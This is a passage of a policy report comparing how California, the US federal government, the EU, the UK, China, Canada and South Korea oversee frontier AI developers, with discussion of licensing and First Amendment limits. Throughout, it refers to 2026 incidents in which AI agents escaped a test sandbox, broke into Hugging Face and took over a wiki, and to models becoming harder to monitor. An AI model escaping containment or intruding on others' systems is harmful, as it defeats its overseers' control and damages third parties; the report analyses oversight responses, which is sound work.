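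The calculation leaves out other reasons a company might comply. A finding that a developer broke its safety promises could frighten customers and help people who sue it. The attorney general might count several violations in one episode, though in the example it would take 80, each with the maximum fine, to match the gain. The company's managers may also want to obey the law. But these pressures are weakest when a violation stays secret, and a company under heavy competitive pressure might value two weeks at far more than $20 million.

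### Newsom's order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California's Government Operations Agency to speed up work on newly passed AI oversight laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). One law creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and another a state registry of AI auditors. The order also revived the "kill switch" from SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Newsom asked a group of experts to study how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. The group included Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

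The agency delivered its report in November, as the order required, and the Governor of California published it on 18 November. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, in addition to the independent testing and the cap on recursive self-improvement described earlier. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have someone verify their plans for shutting down a model. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

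Together, these recommendations would address the main weaknesses of SB 53. Baseline standards would stop companies from choosing their own level of safety, and California would gain a shutdown power that no authority clearly had in July. But someone in state government would need to understand a fast-moving incident well enough to use it. If officials had to rely on the developer to tell them whether the emergency was real, they would probably act too late or shut down the wrong system.

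A governor can direct state agencies, but only a law can impose most of these duties on private companies. On 1 December Newsom said he would sign a second order the following week to prepare agencies for bills that have not passed. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has a bill on the pace of AI development.

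Newsom wants a special session of the legislature because a law passed in one could take effect immediately. The new legislature meets on 7 December, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will more likely make the decision. Becerra has called the report a starting point and says he will move quickly on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

### How Washington could displace state law

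Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by forbidding states to regulate a subject. An executive order can't preempt state law on its own, because the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do so.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, therefore works indirectly. It called for national AI standards and directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

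The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid. It could argue that California is regulating commerce in other states, but this became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Free speech may be a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other controversial content. A safety framework is more technical, so the state would have a stronger defence, but a developer could still object to having to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk.

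The order did not stop states from legislating. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, and Illinois passed its law soon afterwards. Some state laws may still face challenges under the order, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and only Congress could remove that uncertainty.

Congress twice failed to preempt state AI laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed. According to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), the White House published a framework in March 2026 for the "minimally burdensome" national standard it wanted.

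The Great American AI Act, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would freeze state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The freeze would give Congress time to develop a permanent standard, but states would lose their powers whether or not Congress used that time. If the draft became law in early 2027 and covered the Illinois Act, nobody could enforce the audit duty before 2030. A safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and some Democrats had similar complaints.

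The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would instead set a uniform federal standard for frontier developers, with outside auditors to check compliance. This improves on a bare freeze because federal duties would replace the state ones. But a uniform standard is also a ceiling, so states could not strengthen it if Congress chose a weak rule or if a good rule became outdated.

In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep stricter rules. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, that limit would replace California's 15-day limit, but New York could keep its 72-hour limit. Under a uniform standard, the ten-day limit would apply in all three states.

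A federal minimum standard that let states set stricter rules could still lead to lawsuits, because it isn't always clear which rule is stricter. For example, a state might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than federal law does, but define an incident more narrowly. Congress could reduce the problem by comparing rules one by one, or by naming an agency to decide which is stricter.

### One national rule or state experiments

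Supporters of a national rule point out that frontier models reach customers everywhere. In testimony for the 2025 congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. He argued that treating states as laboratories fails when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everyone. People in Ohio, for example, could be affected by rules made by California legislators they did not elect. California accepts part of this argument, since *SB 53* stops its cities and counties from making separate rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

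The federal government also has classified intelligence and testing expertise that no state can match. During a serious incident, a developer's few experts could lose hours answering slightly different questions from several state offices.

The three state laws are very similar, and the revenue test spares most start-ups the heaviest duties, so the complaint about a patchwork of 50 laws is less convincing here. Trump argues in his order that such a patchwork makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. California and New York can accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of their own incident reporting, so Congress could simplify reporting without abolishing the rest of the state laws.

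Thierer's other complaint could still apply even though the states' laws are similar. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). A developer will probably follow the strictest rule everywhere rather than build a separate, less carefully tested model for the other 47 states. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore, in effect, apply nationwide without a vote in Congress.

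Supporters of state laws answer that the alternative has been no binding rule. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," said Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois Act in the state senate. States have also learned from one another. New York shortened California's reporting deadline and gave the work to an office with rule-making power, and Illinois added audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, which also appears in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could base a national law on that consensus.

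If developers behave the same way in every state, it will be hard to tell which state's law is working. A fall in accidents could be due to New York's rules, Illinois's audits or the companies' own fear of a repeat of July's events. The state offices will be easier to compare. By the end of 2027, it should be possible to see whether New York's specialists ask better questions than California's emergency planners, and whether either office finds a problem that the developer had missed. A federal freeze passed before then would end the comparison soon after it began.

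Congress has a stronger claim than the states to set the rules if it also creates an agency that can enforce them. A national standard backed by adequate staff, inspections and fines large enough to deter violations would protect people in all 50 states and spare developers some duplicate paperwork. But if Congress preempts the state laws and leaves federal review voluntary, it will remove the few binding duties that frontier developers now have.

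## How the EU, the UK, China and other countries assign the task

Part of the job of the European Union's AI Office is to supervise the companies that build the most capable AI models. It can demand documents, test models and ask for changes, and the European Commission, which it belongs to, can fine companies that refuse. The US Congress has never created a similar office. Most other governments have given parts of this work to existing bodies, and nobody does the rest.

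### How the AI Office supervises a model

The process starts when a developer notifies the Commission that a model has passed or will pass the EU's compute threshold. Like the provider of any general-purpose model, the company must keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on the model to understand it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act also requires the company to reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, protect the model from intruders and test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would.

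The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The code of practice adds detail, but a company that signs it still writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk to accept. The code does set fixed deadlines, giving signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI has filed an EU incident report about the German wiki that its agents took over.

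Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office enforces definitions it has little control over. A developer has to decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy, or shared list, of these choices so that officials could compare companies without telling them what to choose. This would help a small staff notice that one company had stopped testing much earlier than its rivals, but it would not set a minimum standard.

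Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies, but the Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the Office's powers escalate from there. Under Article 91, the Office can require a company to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, using the company's software interface or even the source code. It can also evaluate a model after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel,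 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026.

Under Article 93, the Office can tell a company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A company that doesn't cooperate can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which Christoph puts at over €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas enforcement of the EU's data protection law depends on national authorities, some of which have been slow.

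No step in this sequence requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The corrective powers also apply to the European market. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, Europeans would lose access to it, but OpenAI's staff in San Francisco could keep using it to write code and run experiments.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

Most of these duties had applied to developers since August 2025, but the Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel it. The European Commission played down the change beforehand, saying that its first choice would be "technical compliance dialogues", the discussions it already held with companies about their safety practices, and that it would use the new powers where these were not sufficient.

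The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office assumed companies had used the preparatory year to draft their documents and check whether their models posed systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter more than the requests because an employee may reveal something that a company's lawyers would leave out.

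The Commission was blunter in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. But *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

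The Office then turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that its first requests to leading developers had covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the Office asked whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

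In November the Office sent both companies more questions, some drafted by the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the questions covered every instance of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. An investigator would have wanted to ask similar questions in July.

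It is less certain whether the companies have to answer. Lawyers told Euronews that the research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. The Office can reasonably reply that both companies sell models in Europe, and that it cannot judge how well they control the risks of those models without knowing how they contain the models during tests. This argument is weaker for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A court may never have to decide, because the companies can avoid both a fine and a precedent by answering the questions.

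By the end of November the Office had announced no evaluation, corrective order or fine over the break-ins. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, had told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's political group, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. In November a group of civil society organisations asked EU leaders to support the whole range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

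The Commission's record with social media suggests this could take years. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms, and fined X €120 million two years later. At that pace, a fine over the July break-in would come in the second half of 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced every model involved. Requests and binding commitments can work much faster, so the Office's influence on current models will depend mainly on those.

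The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond to a fine. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Every developer involved in the break-ins is American, so a large fine could start a trade dispute with the US.

### The Office's staff and the Digital Omnibus

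The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. Most of its staff worked on other things, such as research funding and helping European companies adopt AI. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen said, in a parliamentary reply, that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

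That makes the safety team only slightly larger than CAISI and less than half the size of AISI. Unlike them, it also has to prepare cases that might go to court. The team has little more than one person for each of the more than 30 providers it has to question. Touzet proposes concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. Five such companies would get seven or eight people each, enough to read the documents carefully but probably not enough to repeat many of the tests.

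The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. In the meantime, the Office can draw on expertise from its Scientific Panel and from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. Hungary has suggested stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Inspectors who saw tests as they happened would depend much less on companies' written accounts, but the Office would first have to recruit them, and developers outside the EU would have to let them in.

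The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the Office more to do. Its best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of many products whose developer, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. The Office now also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control and much of finance.

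For a product such as ChatGPT, the Office can now follow a problem from the model to the application that people use, without waiting for a national regulator to share what it knows. But it must also handle complaints about ordinary products, which will outnumber questions about containment and often be more urgent politically. The amendments kept the research exemption, so the Office's new authority applies almost entirely after release.

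### The UK: a regulator for most uses of AI, none for its development

Britain has no law on frontier models. Since a white paper in 2023, successive governments have left AI to the regulators of the sectors that use it. The Financial Conduct Authority deals with banks that use AI to approve loans, the medicines regulator with diagnostic software, and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data. This works reasonably well for many uses, because a financial regulator already knows how to recognise unfair lending.

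Relying on sector regulators does not work for AI development, which is not a sector. Suppose a laboratory in London tests a model, and an agent escapes its sandbox and breaks into a hospital's computers. The Information Commissioner could ask whether the hospital had protected its patients' records. The police could investigate the intrusion under the Computer Misuse Act but, like American prosecutors, they would struggle to show that anyone intended it. No regulator would have inspected the sandbox before the test or be responsible for examining it afterwards. The Information Commissioner comes closest, since data protection law covers personal data in a training set, but that law is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run.

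The example is not far-fetched, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and AISI could not order the company to fix anything.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to write these rules. It has still not introduced a frontier AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that wants to lead on regulation but can't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

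In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that one reason not to legislate alone was that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Britain is a much smaller market than the EU or the United States, so a developer that disliked a British licensing rule could launch elsewhere first. British banks and hospitals might then lack the strongest tools for finding flaws in their own software while attackers abroad had them.

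This objection is fair against a demanding licence but much less convincing against a duty to report serious incidents or give AISI access, because the large developers already accept comparable duties in California and Europe and have kept selling there. A developer with laboratories in Britain would also find it harder to leave than one that only sells there.

The government has meanwhile tried a narrower route, proposing a new clause in mid-October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would turn some of AISI's voluntary access into a legal right. But the clause shares a problem with the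 American export controls in June, which also gave officials broad discretion without a published standard. A British order to inspect a laboratory in California would also be hard to enforce if the company refused.

On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's oversight in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among other things, Britain lacks a legal right of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, controls on training and internal deployment, enforceable containment and a power to stop dangerous activity. Together, these would give Britain nearly all the powers of a complete overseer. The list also gives a fair idea of how little the sector regulators can do about development now, although the country has one of the best testing institutes in the world.

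### China: approval before public release, ethics review before research

China divides the work among three bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China controls public release, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology shapes technical standards and industrial policy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research ethics. None of them has a general duty to supervise frontier developers.

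Among China's regulators, the Cyberspace Administration has the most immediate power. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the agency before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials call this process a filing, but they can ask for changes or delay approval, so in practice it works much like a licence.

A 2024 technical standard set out what companies had to check before applying. Staff had to examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. They also had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to decline at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

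These tests mostly concern content, such as political material the government forbids, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. A model could score highly on them and still be able to break out of a sandbox. The system shows that a government can require permission for every major public model without preventing a competitive industry from growing. It severely restricts freedom of expression, but this is because of what officials look for. In principle, a government could use the same kind of approval process to test models for hacking ability or for whether they can be contained.

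Registration comes too late to affect training or internal testing, and a laboratory that offers nothing to the mainland public can avoid it. Ethics review starts earlier, because researchers must get a committee's approval before they begin. Measures that the science ministry and nine other government bodies issued in 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies working on ethically sensitive AI to set up these committees. Each committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts and people trained in ethics or law, and some members must come from outside the organisation.

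For work on algorithms, the committee must consider whether the system will be reliable and controllable, and whether there is a sensible emergency plan. A competent committee could therefore ask most of the questions an inspector would have wanted to ask OpenAI before its July tests, including how the sandbox reached the internet and who could shut the agents down.

Some projects need a second review by experts appointed by a government department. They include projects to develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks, and models that can mobilise public opinion. Both reviews normally take up to 30 days. In an emergency, the committee should decide within 72 hours.

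Few governments have a comparable power over AI research itself, but the effect of this power on frontier laboratories is hard to judge. Most projects go through only the first committee, which the developer sets up and staffs. Its members may know a great deal about protecting volunteers in a medical trial but little about containing an AI agent. The categories for a second review are vague enough that a company could avoid one by describing a general-purpose model as something else. Public cases of a committee stopping a frontier model's training are also hard to find. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft rules to adapt the system to AI, which suggests that officials found the general measures too loose.

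China's division of oversight also leaves a gap between project approval and launch. An ethics committee may approve a project whose model later becomes far more capable than the application described, and the Cyberspace Administration may not see that model until the company wants to launch it. Until then, the company can use it internally for months with no routine outside check on how well the model is contained.

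### Canada and South Korea

Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who studies technology policy, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026 that the country had no regulator for this work. One of the two approaches to building one that he described, in an answer reproduced on openparliament.ca, was a bill that combined privacy reform with a risk-based regulator for a wide range of AI systems, similar to the EU's. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

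Owen doubts that Canada will return to that model. He expects governments to put smaller, more specialised teams in several regulators, each dealing with the kinds of AI it understands. He would use an online harms law for chatbots and other consumer products, with duties to assess risks and publish information. He thinks systemic risks need separate treatment, and notes that health care and finance already have their own authorities.

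His plan would cover more than Canada does now, and it avoids asking one agency to understand everything from school chatbots to bank software. But it would lead to the British problem unless one of those teams was assigned to the laboratories. Canada has had an AI safety institute since 2024, but it does research and cannot compel a company to do anything. If a Canadian laboratory's AI agents broke into another company, the police would probably be the first public body with any power to investigate.

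South Korea has gone further without creating a separate regulator. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the job to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The threshold is the same as California's, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

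The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 seconds. The government also promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Korean companies that depend on the ministry for research money and computing power may still follow its orders. That dependence has a drawback, though, because the ministry is also responsible for the success of the country's AI industry.

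### The five powers compared

The scores below apply only to frontier development and release, not to the use of AI by banks, hospitals or employers. A 2 means a public body has a substantial power it can use on a leading developer, a 1 means the power is voluntary, narrow or thinly staffed, and a 0 means no public body has it. For judgement, the score reflects expertise, since that matters more than legal authority. Two scores were hard to decide. The EU gets a 2 for information even though its reach over unreleased models is in dispute, and China gets a 1 for permission because its approval system is strict at release but leaves most research to in-house committees. Adding up the rows would be misleading, because expert testing in one country cannot make up for another country's lack of power to stop a test.

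| System | Information | Judgement | Permission | Correction | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2: binding requests | 1: 38 people in the safety team | 0 | 1: orders about models on the EU market | 2: up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK | 1: voluntary access; wider powers proposed | 2: AISI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1: mainly at registration | 1: tests focus on content | 1: public release and some research | 1: can suspend public services | 1: mainly for public services |
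| Canada | 0 | 1: research institute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1: reports on models above 10^26 operations | 1: ministry and a safety institute | 0 | 1: orders to stop or correct violations | 1: about $20,000 |

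## Licensing and approval before training or release

Much of the debate about licensing AI developers goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published in July 2023. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that a model can spread beyond anyone's control once someone publishes or steals it. If so, a government that waits for harm before acting may be unable to undo it.

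The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was licensing, which bars a company from starting an activity until a public authority approves it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been more definite two months earlier, telling a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale. In May 2025, however, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the country's lead in AI.

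In 2025, by contrast, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. After the break-ins of July 2026, stricter proposals gained many more supporters. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports and others in asking the Senate for binding government safety standards. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

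Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does under its voluntary review.

### Where a licence could attach

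A company applying for a licence gives a regulator evidence that it meets a standard, and the regulator approves, refuses or approves with conditions. The regulator can then inspect the work and suspend the licence if the company breaks the conditions. What the licence covers determines how early the regulator gets involved and what evidence it can ask for.

A company licence would work like a banking licence. Officials would examine a developer's security, managers and procedures for containing tests before it could do frontier research. As with the company-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, they would not have to assess every model. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. Withdrawing its licence would close the whole business, so officials might hesitate to do so for anything short of a disaster.

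Data centres are easier to find than training runs. About 30,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in roughly three months, and they would need about 40 megawatts including cooling, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. A licence could require a data centre's operator to keep records of big jobs, identify its largest customers and be able to cut them off. However, the operator may know very little about what a customer's model can do, and a developer could split its work among several sites.

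Requiring a licence for a training run would let officials check beforehand how the developer plans to protect the model's weights and when it will pause training for tests. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the developer would have to predict its abilities from smaller models. Such predictions can miss the unexpected abilities that worried Anderljung and colleagues. The law would also have to specify which training runs need a licence, which raises the same problems as compute thresholds.

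A permit for internal deployment avoids the forecasting problem because the model can already be tested. Regulators could require one when a company first gives a new model broad access to its systems. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a permit meant for ordinary staff use might have come too late. A separate permit for hazardous tests would have suited that case better. An inspector who asked for a list of every connection between the sandbox and other systems would have had a good chance of noticing the package service.

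Release is the easiest stage to define, and by then the developer has the most evidence about the model. A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release. It defines a frontier model as one whose capabilities, including those it could gain through modification, pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition avoids the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. For an open-weight model, the approval decision before release is the last chance to prevent copies from spreading.

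### Reactors, drugs and pathogens

A legislature could require permission at more than one stage, as the United States does for nuclear reactors and new drugs. U.S. controls on dangerous pathogens are a closer match for AI research inside a company, because they apply whether or not a laboratory has a product to sell.

| | Nuclear reactors | New drugs | Listed pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Company building or running the plant | Company or researcher sponsoring the drug | Any laboratory, public or private |
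| What needs permission | Construction and operation | Trials in people, then sale | Possession, use and transfer |
| Main evidence | Analysis of the design and possible accidents | Laboratory and animal data, then controlled trials | Safety and security plans, with background checks on staff |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Applicant | Sponsor | Laboratory |
| If the regulator does nothing | The work cannot start | Trials can start after 30 days, but sales cannot | The work cannot start |

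The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally issues a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, though companies can now apply for both together. The applicant has to show reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. For much of the evidence, engineers assume that a pipe breaks or a pump stops, then show that the fuel will stay cool and that the containment building will hold any radioactive material that escapes. The commission also stations its own inspectors at operating plants.

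*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of US law, argues that frontier AI needs similar protection against accidents, such as disconnecting systems from outside networks and preventing a model's weights from leaving. A developer would assume that its agents will try to escape and show that the sandbox can hold them, which is much easier than determining whether they would ever try. Reactor licensing reviews have often taken years, though, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Even that would be too long for many AI models, which their developers replace within months.

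Drug law shows how much the burden of proof matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking its maker for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

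Congress set a lighter rule for drug research. A sponsor can begin trials in people 30 days after applying unless the FDA imposes a hold, which it can do if information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. Under a similar rule for AI, an ordinary hacking test could begin after a short wait, but officials could stop one whose containment plan was incomplete. The developer would still need explicit approval to release the model.

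The pathogen controls date mainly from a 2002 law that Congress passed after someone mailed letters containing anthrax. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed microbe or toxin has to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and government inspectors visit the laboratory. A few experiments also need specific approval, such as making a listed microbe resistant to the drugs that treat it. For most other experiments, officials approve only the site and the people, and the laboratory chooses its own research.

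These controls depend on a list, so a newly created virus may fall outside them. Other biosafety rules depend on federal funding, including the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on genetic engineering, which bind institutions that receive its money for such research, and a 2024 federal policy on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. A private company that took no federal money and worked with an unlisted virus could avoid all of these rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the 2024 policy and to develop a plan for research that is not federally funded.

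This gap would be much worse for AI, because private investors and customers pay for nearly all frontier development. A licensing rule attached to research grants would bind university laboratories that could never afford to train a frontier model, but it would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Prior restraint and the pace of rulemaking

American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or rules that block speech before it happens. A licensing requirement for AI might count as one if the First Amendment protects the model as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is protected speech.

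Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another as protected speech, but probably not a model's weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. An appeals panel found that readable source code was protected speech, but did not extend this to code that only a computer can use. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it does not bind other judges. Mark and Scher also expect courts to treat text that people produce with a model as their own speech, so limits on a model could restrict its users' speech.

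The government faces the hardest legal test when it forbids publication outright. In 1971 it failed to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test in a separate opinion in that case was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a district judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A law that let officials classify AI research and forbid its publication would probably have to meet this test. The break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence of danger than it had when Mark and Scher were writing, but the danger they show is not comparable to that of a hydrogen bomb.

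A licence for releasing a model would more likely count as an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow these if the law has clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Much of this comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The last requirement would remove much of licensing's appeal to safety advocates, because it would put the burden of proof on the regulator rather than on the applicant, who bears it when a drug or reactor needs approval.

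A licensing law can avoid some of these requirements if it is content-neutral, meaning that it does not single out particular ideas or subjects. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permits for large events in its parks without applying all the requirements it had set for film licensing. A requirement to keep a model in a sealed sandbox looks content-neutral. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because it examines the words the model produces. If judges considered the rule content-based, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

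Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching designated terrorist organisations to resolve disputes peacefully, even without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less sure that every court would accept a more speculative danger, such as losing control of a model. A licence for data centres or hazardous tests should be easier to defend than one for publishing open weights, because running a test doesn't involve publishing anything.

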